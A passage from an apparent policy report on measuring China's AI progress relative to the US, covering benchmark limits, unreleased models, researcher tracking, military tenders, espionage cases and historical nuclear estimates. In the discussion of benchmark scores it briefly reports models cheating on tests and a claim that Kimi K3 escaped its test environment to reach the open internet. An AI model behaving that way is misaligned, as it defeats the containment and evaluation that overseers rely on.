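A model may be capable of more than a test shows, because results depend on how testers use it. Models scored 5% to 10% higher on the mathematics benchmarks when CAISI gave them a prompt supplied by Z.ai. Testers also limit how long a model can work. PortBench allowed one million tokens by a weighted count, and the simulated network attack allowed 100 million. A state that wanted to break into a foreign network could allow far more and build special tools for the model.

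The developer can also improve a released model quickly. Z.ai made GLM-5.3 from the same base model as GLM-5.2 and changed only the later rounds of training, as Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026) describes. The new version came out about two months after the old one and scored much higher. A test of GLM-5.2 in June therefore measured that model but understated what Z.ai could soon achieve with the same base model.

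Scores can also overstate what a model can do on new tasks if it saw the test questions in training or cheated. Khanna cites a researcher who reported that Kimi K3 had escaped a test environment and reached the open internet. A score is a reliable minimum for a model's ability only if the tasks were new to the model and the testers checked how it solved them.

The most important models these tests miss are those the rival has not released. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian notes that evaluations over the past year have consistently shown Chinese models behind, yet many Americans still suspect a hidden advantage. Qian attributes this suspicion mostly to anxiety, and found that nobody in Washington could say how large a lead would be enough. The evidence supports Qian that the released models are behind, but testing them can't rule out a better model that no outsider has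 used.

### The unreleased-model gap on both sides

Developers on both sides hold models back for a while, and a public lag mixes those delays with the real difference in capability. The relationship is:

**Lag between internal models = public lag + time the American developer waited − time the Chinese developer waited**

OpenAI announced o3 almost four months before selling access to it through its programming interface. That delay accounts for the entire difference between the 3.3-month and 7.1-month lags. A delay in June 2026 involved the government. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports that on 23 June the Trump administration was still debating how Anthropic should release Fable 5 and Mythos 5. By mid-July, Fable 5 was in Arena's public rankings.

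According to Interconnects, Z.ai probably releases a model within days of finishing it, while OpenAI and Anthropic usually take months. It calls this the most important reason why Chinese models seem to keep up, and says the two American companies very likely have far better models internally. This is an informed outsider's opinion, and Z.ai's completion dates are not public. If a Chinese model comes out 7 months after its American equivalent, and the American developer waited 3 months to release its model while the Chinese one waited a week, the internal lag is almost 10 months.

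The danger for early warning is that a Chinese developer starts delaying its releases. If it held its model back for six months, the internal lag in the same example would be only four months, but the public lag would grow. Outsiders would see no new Chinese model and conclude that China was slowing down.

Little is known about Chinese models that outsiders haven't tested. The clearest case is GLM-5.3. When Z.ai announced it, the company planned to let selected security partners test the model first, then offer wider access, and publish the parameters about two weeks later. In November Tom's Hardware cited a Reuters report that Z.ai had postponed releases because it had less access to advanced chips. If that is the reason, the company probably has no finished model waiting. But a developer keeping its best model private could give the same explanation, and the two situations would look alike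 from outside.

### What Chinese analysts can test

Most American frontier models are closed, so Chinese analysts cannot download them the way American analysts download DeepSeek's. They can query the public versions, though, and Anthropic's claims about fraudulent accounts suggest that developers' access rules have not kept them out. On the day Moonshot released K3, it had scores for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to compare with K3's.

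Tests of public versions can underestimate what American models can do in sensitive domains, because developers add filters that block dangerous requests and a blocked request counts as a failure. CAISI tested American models with those filters switched off, which ordinary customers cannot do. The US government can therefore measure these models' capabilities more fully than China can by testing the public versions.

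However, Americans publish much of what Chinese analysts can't measure. Developers usually release a new model with a system card, which reports its test results and risks. The July report on GLM-5.2 even gives unfiltered scores for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Anyone in Beijing could read that it scored 57% on a benchmark of exploit development, while Opus 4.8 scored 38%. A rival can learn from such figures how far a restricted model has advanced and which capabilities are already possible, even without access to the model.

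Tom's Hardware reports that American developers have begun to obscure the written-out reasoning their models show users. A rival can use that reasoning to judge how a model works and to train a copy. Chinese analysts can still score the final answers.

### If China stops publishing weights

Having a model's weights, or parameters, makes testing much easier. To test GLM-5.2, CAISI downloaded the weights and ran the model on its own servers. That way, Z.ai, the model's Chinese developer, could not record CAISI's private test questions, swap in a different model, or cut off access halfway through. Outsiders can also use the weights to count a model's parameters and look for traces of the chips used in training.

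Some Chinese models have long been available only through an interface. Epoch AI lists an interface-only version of Alibaba's Qwen Plus from April 2025, and Qwen3-Max from September. Its data also suggest that estimates of Chinese models would be less certain without open weights. Epoch's range for Qwen3-Max is 139.8 to 153.2, about twice as wide as its range for the open-weight Qwen3-235B Thinking, and it labels its estimate of Qwen3-Max's training compute "speculative" rather than "likely". The closed release may not be the only cause, since Epoch has much narrower ranges for closed American models that many people have tested.

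Alibaba has since kept its larger Qwen 4 closed as well, according to Tom's Hardware, though its smaller Qwen 3.8-27B is open-weight. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese model in the November ranking, is also open-weight. So Chinese developers have not generally moved away from open release, although Alibaba is keeping its largest models closed.

If other developers followed Alibaba, analysts could still buy access and calculate a lag, but with wider margins of error and fewer private tests. The results might resemble the joint test of Kimi K3, which used one main benchmark instead of several and gave no estimate in months. If developers also stopped selling access to their best models, the public record would end at the last release. Analysts would then need evidence from inside the developers to know whether Chinese progress had stopped or was continuing out of public view.

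## Researchers, publications and procurement records

A developer that keeps its best model private still needs people to build it, and most of those people have left a record of where they studied, worked or published. Governments leave records too, because an army or province buying AI often has to tell suppliers what it wants. Anyone can read this material, and some of it appears before the model or weapon it concerns.

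### Following the researchers

Analysts study a developer's staff by looking up its papers' authors in a bibliographic database. The database shows what else each person has published and which university or employer each paper listed for them. In date order, these affiliations give a rough career history.

Zegart and Johnston (2025), in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, applied this method to the five papers DeepSeek had published by early 2025. The Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University, published the study with the university's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) and added two later papers in June 2026.

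| | April 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 5 | 7 |
| Authors | 223 | 356 |
| Authors with known affiliations | 201 | 271 |
| Only ever at Chinese institutions | 111 (55%) | 145 (54%) |
| Ever at an American institution | 49 | 80 |
| Median citations per author | 249 | 681 |

Of the 49 researchers with American ties in the first study, 31 had spent only one year in the United States. In the update, 70% of those who had worked or studied in more than one country ended up in China, and a longer stay in America did not make people more likely to remain there. Zegart and Johnston conclude that export controls and spending on compute alone cannot protect the American lead.

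The counts are less exact than they look. Almost a quarter of the 197 people credited on DeepSeek's V3 paper worked on labelling data, business or compliance, so the number of authors overstates the number of researchers. Many people also share the same Chinese name in Latin letters, so a database can merge their careers. The study's list of American affiliations includes Pfizer, Boston Children's Hospital and a cancer centre, which are unlikely places to train language-model researchers. The study also lists DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, as moving repeatedly between China and the United States, although his publicly known education and career were in China. Merged records would exaggerate foreign ties, so the share of authors who never left China may be higher than 55%. They would also inflate citation counts, which weakens the study's finding that DeepSeek's researchers compare well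 with OpenAI's.

Despite these errors, the counts are useful evidence of potential. They suggest that DeepSeek could keep recruiting even if the United States admitted no more Chinese students. But they don't show when the next model will arrive or how good it will be. DeepSeek's first paper listed 86 authors a year before the company released R1, the model that made it famous, but no one could have predicted R1 from those names.

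Migration figures are an even less direct measure of capability. Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026) reports that the number of AI scholars moving to the United States has dropped 89% since 2017, including an 80% drop in the last year. For every 100 who came in 2017, that means 11 came in the latest year and about 55 the year before. The Next Web (2026) reported instead that 80% of the whole decline fell in the last year, which would mean about 82 came the year before.

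Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts the net American gain of AI authors and inventors, arrivals minus departures, at 26 people on a 12-month rolling average in 2025, down from about 325 in 2022. If those are monthly figures, the 2025 gain was roughly 300 people, in a country that has 220,520 AI authors and inventors. The fall will therefore take years to change the size of the American workforce. The data exclude people in China, so they can't show how many researchers went there. They also identify people by their published work, so they may miss a move until the person publishes from the new address.

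### What a technical paper gives away

DeepSeek's V3 paper of December 2024 shows how much a Chinese laboratory may disclose. It gives the size of the model (671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token), the amount of training data (14.8 trillion tokens) and the chip time (2.788 million hours on Nvidia H800s). The formula for open-weight models then gives the training compute, counting only the active parameters:

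6 × 37 × 10⁹ × 14.8 × 10¹² ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Dividing this by the chip time gives about 3.3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second for each H800, a third of its 16-bit peak or a sixth of its 8-bit peak. Both are plausible, so DeepSeek's three figures are at least consistent. About 2,000 H800s could have finished the run in two months. A site with that many chips draws roughly 2 MW, well below what analysts can expect to recognise in satellite images. The paper therefore revealed a run that a search for buildings would probably have missed.

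The paper also leaves out important details. Its abstract describes the training data only as diverse and high-quality. The well-known figure of about $6 million covered only the final training run, as DeepSeek said, but many people took it for the cost of developing the model. Zegart and Johnston cite expert estimates closer to half a billion dollars.

Papers can also reveal a method months before most people understand its effect. In May 2024 DeepSeek's paper on V2, the predecessor of V3, described multi-head latent attention. This method compresses the intermediate results that a language model stores as it generates text, which take up much of the chip's memory. V2 needed 93.3% less memory for these results than an earlier DeepSeek model, so the same memory could handle about 15 times as much text. V2 also used only a small part of its parameters for each token. DeepSeek reported that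 V2 cost 42.5% less to train than the earlier model and could produce text at up to 5.76 times the rate.

DeepSeek used both techniques again in V3, but its efficiency did not alarm investors until January 2025. A specialist could have learned of that efficiency from the V2 paper eight months earlier, though the figures were DeepSeek's own. The paper was one of several public signs that most observers missed.

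Chinese developers have commercial reasons to publish this much. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for Congress's US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, explains that open models help new companies attract staff, investors and customers, and let developers build on each other's work. Beijing supports open models because they reduce dependence on foreign technology. A developer that decided it was far enough ahead might no longer see the benefit of publishing.

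Counting papers is much less informative than reading them. According to Stanford HAI, China produced 17.8% of AI publications in 2024 and the United States 7.3%, but the database listed no country for another 39.3%. The United States still led China 46 to 41 among the 100 most-cited papers, compared with 64 to 33 in 2021. These counts cover all AI research, and frontier language models are a small part of it.

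### Tenders, subsidies and local plans

When China's military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), buys something openly, it publishes a request for proposals and later a notice naming the winner. These records show what the PLA wants and who will try to supply it, but not whether the product worked.

In *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) studied the contract winners. They used keyword searches and a language model to find 2,857 award notices from 2023 and 2024 for AI-enabled or autonomous technology, and checked some of the model's work by hand. The notices named 3,789 bidders, of which 1,560 won at least one contract. The team then used company websites and business registers to research the 338 that had won two or more.

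State-owned companies and research institutes with defence ties made up 11 of the 15 most successful suppliers. But nearly three-quarters of the 338 suppliers were companies that reported no state ownership. Together they won 764 contracts, more than either the state-owned companies or the research institutions. Two-thirds of them were founded after 2010, and the vast majority are not under American sanctions. Sanctions aimed at the old defence conglomerates would therefore miss most of the PLA's known AI suppliers, though some of these companies almost certainly have unreported state ties.

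The study provides little evidence about frontier models. The prices in the 2,090 notices that included one add up to $535.5 million, an average of about $256,000, and classified contracts are missing from the data. The number of notices rose from 1,039 in May–December 2023 to 1,249 in the same months of 2024, an increase of 20%, although McFaul and colleagues give it as 16%. They take this as a sign that the PLA was buying more AI, but it could also mean that the PLA was publishing more of what it bought.

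*China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) uses more than 9,000 of the requests, from the same two years, to describe in more detail what the PLA wants. The PLA asked for tools to detect American ships and submarines, to make and recognise deepfakes, and to control more than 80 aircraft at once from over 200 miles away. None of the projects was for a major weapons system, and most had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests they were experiments.

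Tenders can also link a civilian institution to military work. OODA Loop's *China Is Using the Private Sector to Advance Military AI* reports that Shanghai Jiao Tong University won 14 public defence contracts for AI systems in 2023 and 2024, including one for a "maritime kill-web". An American university checking whether a research partner there worked for the military could have found these contracts in public notices.

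Subsidies and local plans show where officials want growth, which may not be where growth happens. Luong reports that Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia offered to cut cloud companies' power bills by as much as half, yet data centres in these regions ran at 20% to 30% of capacity. An analyst who assumed full use would overestimate the computing done there by a factor of three to five. Some Chinese cities also issue computing vouchers, which pay part of a company's bill for renting chips. A voucher scheme may mean that local AI companies are growing fast, or that data centres are short of customers.

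Private investment totals, by contrast, leave out much of what the Chinese state spends. *China has 'nearly erased' America's lead in AI* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports private AI investment in 2025 as $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China. The Next Web points out that the Chinese government also invests through guidance funds, which do not appear in private investment data.

### When the papers stop

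In 1940, according to the Nuclear Museum, the Soviet physicists Georgy Flyorov and Konstantin Petrzhak discovered that uranium nuclei sometimes split without being struck by neutrons. Two years later Flyorov, by then in the army, noticed that articles on nuclear topics had disappeared from recent foreign journals. He concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on an atomic bomb, and wrote to Stalin urging him to restart Soviet research. In Scientific Russia's account, *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, the authorities recalled him from the front in 1943, after intelligence had confirmed the Western project.

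Flyorov was right, but Moscow already knew. Högselius and Klüppelberg write in *Bomb Geographies* that Soviet intelligence sources reported the British and American efforts shortly after Germany invaded in June 1941. These reports made the Kremlin take more interest in its nuclear scientists. The silence may still have helped persuade people. JF Ptak Science Books, a bookseller's blog, quotes Igor Golovin, who worked on the Soviet project, recalling that the lack of any American response to the 1940 discovery was "one of the foundations" of the Soviet belief in an American bomb.

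American physicists began withholding papers on fission in 1940, before their government had decided to build a bomb. Flyorov could therefore infer from the missing articles that the subject had become sensitive, but not how far the Americans had got.

How much a silence proves depends on how likely it would be without any secret:

**Odds after the silence = odds before × (chance of silence if there is a secret advance ÷ chance of silence if there is none)**

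Suppose an analyst thinks a secret advance is 10% likely, and then sees researchers stop publishing. If such silence is 80% likely with an advance and 5% likely without one, the probability of an advance rises to 64%. Flyorov's case was something like this, because physicists rarely all stop publishing on a busy subject at once. If silence is instead 40% likely without an advance, the probability rises only to 18%. These numbers are invented, but recent changes in openness around AI look more like the second case.

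One such change concerns travel. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States. The authorities may have wanted to protect an advance. They may also have feared that travelers would be hired by foreign companies, recruited as agents by intelligence services, or arrested, as a Huawei executive was in Canada in 2018 at American request.

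American laboratories appear to be publishing less of their best work. Stanford HAI found that industry produced 19 of the 100 most-cited AI papers of 2022 but only 6 of the top 100 for 2024. These figures cover companies worldwide, though American ones have long been prominent among them. Part of the drop may come from how Stanford HAI classifies papers. Google alone contributed to seven of the top 100 in 2024, more than the six credited to industry, presumably because Stanford HAI counts papers written with universities separately. The ranking can also change as newer papers collect citations. Where companies are publishing less, ordinary competition can explain it, since methods that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop are valuable trade secrets.

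Chinese researchers who stay at home can still publish, so outsiders can read their papers but can't talk to them at conferences. When an American laboratory stops publishing its methods, its staff still travel and change jobs. It would be more telling, in either country, if one laboratory stopped publishing on one subject while its competitors continued.

Probasco and colleagues report that the Chinese military procurement requests they studied are also no longer online. Officials may have removed them to hide the PLA's plans, because they noticed foreigners reading them, or simply to clear out expired tenders.

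### More than anyone can read

Stanford HAI counted about 258,000 English-language AI publications in 2024, or about 700 a day. Language models can translate and sort them quickly, but people still have to judge what matters. Probasco and her co-authors had a model translate the PLA's requests, then read a large subset themselves and checked translations against the Chinese. This work requires someone who knows Chinese, machine learning and military equipment, and few people know all three. It is also slow. The award notices were 9 to 32 months old when CSET published its study of them, and the requests were 14 to 37 months old.

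Some of the material may also be deliberately false. The PLA can now assume that foreigners read its tenders, and it could easily advertise for a system it didn't want. False tenders would also mislead Chinese suppliers, which is a reason not to publish many, but a few well-chosen ones could mislead foreign analysts for months. A developer could likewise exaggerate a method in a paper or leave out the step that makes it work, and outsiders would struggle to notice unless the developer also released the model's weights.

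## Espionage against AI developers

Papers and tenders contain only what someone was willing to publish. An intelligence service with access inside a developer can learn how an unreleased model scored on internal tests, how the company divides its chips between training and serving customers, when it expects to finish its next model, and what its leaders want to do with that model. With the test scores, the service would no longer have to infer the capabilities of unreleased models from released ones, and with the compute budget, it would have to guess much less about training runs.

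Plans are especially useful for warning because leaders make them before any chips start running. In the invented example where a model becomes dangerous in month 24, a source who reports the plan in month 2 gives 22 months' warning, four more than spotting the data centre would. But the intelligence service must already have that source in month 2. Even a perfect source knows only what the developer knows, and developers can't fully predict a model's abilities before they train it.

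### How services gain and lose access

A human source, someone with legitimate access who passes on information, can explain what colleagues intend, which documents may not show. Intercepted communications reveal what people tell each other remotely, but miss conversations in person. Breaking into a network can yield test results, plans or the model itself, though the intruder may not understand the files.

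Three cases show how long each kind of access can take. They are not averages, and all three are well known because someone exposed them.

| Case | Start | Main result | How access ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who spied for Moscow | 1941 | Described the plutonium bomb in June 1945 | Decoded Soviet messages led to his arrest in 1950 |
| American decoding of Soviet messages | 1943 | First important messages read in 1946 | Moscow changed its ciphers in 1948, probably after a spy's warning |
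| Russian intrusion through the software company SolarWinds | By September 2019 | Reached the company's customers from March 2020 | A security firm that was itself a victim discovered it in December 2020 |

An intelligence service can also lose many sources at once. The New York Times reported in 2017 that China had killed or imprisoned 18 to 20 of the CIA's sources between late 2010 and the end of 2012. As late as 2023, the agency's director, William Burns, spoke of making progress in rebuilding its network. At an AI developer, a source may lose access by changing jobs, and an intruder may lose it when the company replaces its software.

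### Cases against American developers

The best-documented case is that of Linwei Ding, a Chinese national who joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to a personal account between about May 2022 and April 2023. During that time he discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company and began founding another. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

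The material described Google's chips, its network cards and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one machine. It could help someone build a better cluster. The department mentions no model weights or results from unreleased models, so Beijing would have learned little from the files about how capable Google's next model was.

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which requires that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. Prosecutors cited his application for a government talent plan in Shanghai, in which he said he would help China reach the international level in computing infrastructure. In August Judge Vince Chhabria upheld the theft convictions but overturned the espionage convictions (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially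 overturned*, 2026). He saw no sign that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government, and said the evidence merely suggested "an intent to make money off the Chinese government" (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge*, 2026).

Chhabria sentenced Ding on 1 September to a day less than 12 months in prison, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* The Justice Department is appealing the acquittal. On 19 October the State Department sanctioned Ding's company, an incubator that had invested in it, and three firms linked to the incubator. China's Commerce Ministry replied that the country's AI achievements had nothing to do with stolen trade secrets, as Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reports.

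As the case stands, prosecutors have proved theft for commercial gain but not espionage for the Chinese state. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* stresses that a company in China is not the Chinese government. An entrepreneur who keeps stolen designs to himself gives Beijing no warning of American progress. But he may have to share them, because a 2017 Chinese law obliges citizens and organisations to support the state's intelligence work.

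On 30 September 2026, OpenAI found a recording device hidden behind a television in an executive conference room. Federal agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer at the company, on 9 October. Prosecutors charged him with using or trying to use a device to intercept spoken conversations, and alleged that he planned to place more devices. They have not charged anyone with spying, and the case does not involve China. The Korea Times' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying it had "no indication" that he improperly accessed or took model weights, source code or customer data.

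In a filing on 18 October, prosecutors said that Alfozan communicated often with an unnamed member of the Saudi royal family, who had tried to recruit him for an AI initiative in the kingdom. They left open whether he wanted to help himself, a foreign government or both, according to The Straits Times' *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*. By November they had told the court that they were "not aware of any" evidence that he had committed espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted for a foreign government.

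Judge Alex Tse then granted him bail, saying there was "no spy story" before the court for now. At the same hearing, a prosecutor said investigators had found 540 recordings on one of Alfozan's devices, including dozens of OpenAI meetings, and trade-secret material on his computer. The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ* reports that he has pleaded not guilty and that his trial is due to start on 20 January. Recordings of executives could reveal plans and intentions that outside observers don't know about, but nobody has shown that any government received them.

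Prosecutors did prove a foreign state's involvement in an earlier case at Twitter, where a jury convicted a former manager in 2022 of acting as a Saudi agent. The US Department of Justice's *Former Twitter Employee Found Guilty of Acting as an Agent* describes the bribery scheme, in which he provided information about Twitter's users rather than its technology.

### Why so few cases are public

The shortage of public cases is weak evidence that states are not spying on AI developers. A prosecution requires someone to notice the theft, identify the thief and prove the case in open court. Governments also sometimes decline to charge known spies to protect the sources that exposed them. Theodore Hall, a physicist at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the American atomic bomb, gave secrets to the Soviet Union. The FBI questioned him in 1951 but never charged him, partly because a trial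 could have revealed that the United States was reading Soviet messages. The public learned about him in the 1990s. Historians identified another Soviet spy at Los Alamos, Oscar Seborer, only in 2019.

Companies also leave breaches unreported. In July 2024 the New York Times reported that a hacker had entered an internal OpenAI discussion forum early in 2023 and taken details about the design of its technology. OpenAI's leaders told staff but did not tell the public or the FBI, because they believed the hacker was a private individual without ties to a foreign government.

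### What is public about American collection

No confirmed case of American spying inside a Chinese AI laboratory appears to be public. The CIA does openly seek Chinese sources, and in May 2025 it released two Mandarin-language videos encouraging Communist Party officials to contact it. The videos were not aimed specifically at AI researchers, and the CIA has not said whether anyone useful responded.

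In 2014 Der Spiegel and the New York Times reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) had broken into Huawei's network, read internal email and obtained source code for some products. The reports used documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. Huawei now designs most of China's AI chips, but the leak doesn't show whether the NSA still has access. In September, American agencies judged that Beijing probably knew about the distillation of American models. They may also have relied on secret collection for that judgment, but they published nothing that would let outsiders tell.

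The United States and China have different opportunities to spy on each other's AI developers. American developers recruit from around the world, and AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) cites an estimate that nearly half of top-tier AI researchers are originally from China. Chinese intelligence services can put pressure on relatives who still live there, though a researcher's origin is not evidence of disloyalty. American services have fewer chances to meet Chinese researchers, because many have never worked or studied abroad and the Chinese government discourages the leading ones from visiting the United States. But American agencies have long experience of intercepting communications and breaking into networks, which they can do without their targets traveling.

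### A proposal for a joint organisation

In August 2026 IFP proposed that the NSA, CIA and FBI devote more of their collection to Chinese AI regulators, executives, leading researchers and chip companies. The three agencies would set up a joint organisation for Chinese technology, whose staff would share a location, leadership and computer systems. Analysts there and in the military and satellite-imagery agencies would have access to all the raw intelligence on these targets, from both human sources and intercepts.

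The purpose of spying on AI developers is what intelligence officers call indications and warning. Analysts decide in advance which signs would point to a dangerous development, watch for them, and alert leaders when enough appear. For AI, these signs might include a sudden shift of chips from serving customers to research, or new restrictions on who may use an internal model. IFP wants this analysis to show when Chinese AI poses an imminent risk, where buyers are evading chip controls, and whether Chinese developers are breaking safety commitments. It also wants agencies to hire private AI specialists to help interpret the intelligence.

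These proposals suggest that agencies now hold relevant intelligence in separate systems, that some analysts can't see the raw material, and that too few analysts understand AI well. This is an inference, because a public report can't describe classified arrangements and the White House may already have ordered some of the changes in the secret annex to its June memorandum. The joint organisation would speed up assessment, but a single disloyal analyst with access to everything could expose far more sources than one who sees only a part.

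### When watching becomes stealing

A spy who can report a rival's progress can often copy the work too. Soviet spies did both with the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build the atomic bomb. Moscow learned of the British and American work in 1941, almost four years before the first test, but made limited use of the warning. It set up only a small programme in 1943, and Stalin did not order an all-out effort until August 1945, after the United States had bombed Hiroshima.

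The stolen designs helped him more. In June 1945 Fuchs gave his Soviet contact a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, closely followed the American design. A congressional committee concluded in 1951 that spying had saved the Soviet programme at least 18 months. The American lead between first tests was 49 months. If the committee was right, the lead would have been at least 67 months without spying, so espionage cut it by more than a quarter.

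The committee could not inspect the Soviet programme. Some historians think the programme's speed depended on its supply of uranium, which spies could not provide. Soviet scientists also repeated much of the American work because their superiors feared the stolen information was false.

Stolen model weights could shorten a lead much faster than a stolen bomb design, which still requires years of industrial work to use. A state with suitable chips could run a stolen model almost immediately. AI Frontiers notes that copying even terabytes of weights would be trivial for someone with unrestricted access. The thief would still need compute to run the model widely and skilled people to build a successor, so one theft would not remove the whole lead.

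The side that is behind has more to gain from theft. Access to a stronger American laboratory could give China the technology as well as warning of American progress, while the United States would mainly get warning from access to a weaker Chinese one. A company that discovers an intruder can rarely tell whether the aim was to monitor its progress or to steal its technology. A 2014 American directive barred intelligence agencies from collecting trade secrets to give American companies a competitive advantage, but Beijing cannot check whether they comply.

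### Security and visibility

RAND, an American research institute, has defined five security levels for protecting model weights. SL1 should stop amateurs, SL2 professional but opportunistic attackers, and SL3 criminal groups and malicious insiders. SL4 should withstand routine operations by the most capable states, and SL5 those states' top-priority operations. According to AI Frontiers, attackers at the highest level can have more than 1,000 people and spend years on a single operation.

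Protection at SL5 might require isolated servers in fortified buildings, checks on the supply of components, and continuous monitoring of staff. If American developers achieved it, they would protect their lead and could also stop Beijing from seeing their unreleased models. Chinese leaders might then assume that the Americans were further ahead than they were. American leaders might likewise overestimate China's progress if Chinese laboratories became harder to infiltrate. Proposals that rely on each side seeing the other's projects, including MAIM, would be harder to carry out.

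The conflict is less severe if developers protect the weights but let some information about progress out. Sella Nevo, the lead author of RAND's study, told AI Frontiers that SL5 would not mean isolating a whole company, because most staff don't need direct access to the full weights. Those staff would still know about test results and plans, so a rival might still get some warning even if stealing the model became almost impossible.

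Developers could also publish the results themselves. IFP recommends that American companies disclose how much better their internal models are than their public ones. It argues that disclosing general technical measures would not change the balance between the United States and China, since leading developers in both countries probably know them already. IFP would still keep some breakthroughs secret. Beijing could read the disclosures without a spy, but it would have to decide whether to believe them, and Chinese developers would not have to reciprocate.

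### Deception and double agents

A double agent pretends to work for one intelligence service while working for another. In 1987 a Cuban defector revealed that almost all the CIA's supposed agents in Cuba were doubles, so Cuban intelligence had been choosing much of what they told the CIA. In AI, a double agent could invent an impressive test score to make a rival overspend, or falsely report that a training run had failed to make it relax. The service receiving these reports couldn't check them by testing the model, because it wouldn't have the model, and it might think several planted reports confirmed one another.

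Suppose, for illustration, that analysts think a breakthrough is 10% likely, and that a given source is four times as likely to report one when it is real as when it isn't. Two independent sources reporting it would raise the probability to 64%, but two sources repeating the same person's story would raise it only to 31%. A known double agent's report might deserve no weight. Compute estimates and other outside evidence help because a double agent can't easily change them, although they may be too imprecise to disprove a false score.

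Defenders can also deceive thieves. IFP recommends that American agencies and companies identify industrial spies and mislead them. According to a later account by Gus Weiss, a White House official, the CIA supplied flawed technology to Soviet collectors during the 1980s after a KGB officer revealed what they were looking for. False plans planted in an AI laboratory could likewise waste a thief's time. But if Beijing also used its access to judge American progress, the plans could lead it to believe wrongly that a dangerous model was close to completion.

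## How accurate estimates of secret weapons programmes have been

Intelligence services have estimated rivals' secret weapons programmes since the Second World War. Governments have declassified many of these estimates, and inspectors, defectors and historians have established what several of the programmes were really doing. Most of the evidence concerns American estimates of nuclear programmes, because the United States has released the most files.

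### The German and Soviet bombs

German physicists began a uranium project in 1939, and many of the scientists behind the American project feared that Germany was ahead. In 1942 the German army concluded that a bomb would come too late for the war and gave up control of the work. The Americans continued to overestimate the German project for more than two years. In November 1944, Alsos, a mission that followed the Allied armies to find German scientists and their papers, searched a physicist's files in Strasbourg. American leaders could then be sure that Germany was far from building a bomb.

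The belief that Nazi Germany was close to building an atomic bomb has not entirely disappeared. Werner Heisenberg's team never achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction, yet the CIA historian Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, describes Heisenberg as on the verge of building a bomb when the Americans captured him.

American guesses about the Soviet bomb were wrong in the other direction. Leslie Groves, the general who ran the Manhattan Project, predicted the Soviets would need 20 years, and President Truman thought they would never manage it, according to War on the Rocks' *(W)Archives*. Intelligence analysts expected it sooner, estimating in October 1946 that the Soviets would have a bomb between 1950 and 1953. By July 1948 they considered mid-1953 the most probable date and mid-1950 the earliest possible. They repeated this estimate on 24 August 1949, five days before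 the first Soviet test. Further analysis had made the estimate more precise but less accurate, and the most probable date was almost four years too late.

The analysts had reasoned from the Soviet Union's uranium supply. Prewar surveys suggested that the country had little good ore, and the United States and Britain were buying up foreign supplies and restricting exports of equipment. A March 1948 report assumed that the export restrictions were working. But by 1946 the Soviets were mining usable deposits in the Urals that Western analysts did not know about.

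Better evidence came from a source at a chemical plant in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, who reported that the plant was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium a month to the Soviet Union. The whole United States produced 3 to 5 tons a year. Calcium that pure was useful on such a scale only for making uranium metal, and shipping papers showed some of it going to a Soviet uranium plant. The shipments were enough to make up to 60 tons of uranium a month, which would have used up all the uranium the analysts thought the Soviets had in less than four years. The analysts decided that the ore figures were right and that the Soviets could not sustain such a large project.

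The analysts also calculated a worst case. In June 1947 they thought the Soviets had at best a small test reactor. The Americans had reached that stage in December 1942, 31 months before their first bomb test, so the analysts added 31 months to June 1947 and got January 1950, which they called the "absolute lower limit". The Soviet reactor had in fact started in December 1946, and the bomb test came 32 months later. American experience was therefore an excellent guide to this stage, although Steury argues that it was a poor guide to the Soviet timetable. The worst case was only about four months too late, but the analysts had discounted it because of the uranium figures.

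American intelligence was much better at detecting the explosion than at predicting it. The Soviets tested their bomb on 29 August 1949, and on 3 September an American aircraft flying from Japan to Alaska collected radioactive particles. Burr (2009), introducing the declassified files, writes that the detection network had been running routinely only since that spring. It had raised 111 earlier alerts, all with natural causes such as earthquakes. These false alarms did little harm, because the Air Force could check an alert by sending up more planes. The CIA's director told Truman about the abnormal radioactivity on 9 September, according to Foreign Policy, and Truman announced the test on 23 September. Three days before the announcement, CIA analysts who had no access to this work were still giving mid-1953 as the most probable date for a Soviet bomb.

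According to Jackson's summary in *Book Review Roundtable*, the historian Vince Houghton argues that American intelligence succeeded against Germany because Groves controlled all of it, and failed against the Soviet Union because nobody had such control. The paper of 20 September supports his explanation of the Soviet failure. But the Alsos mission could also enter German laboratories behind an invading army, which was never possible in the Soviet Union.

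### China's first test

A country cannot test a bomb until everything it needs is ready, so analysts in effect calculated the date this way:

**Earliest test = latest of (date the site is ready, date the nuclear material is ready, date the device is ready)**

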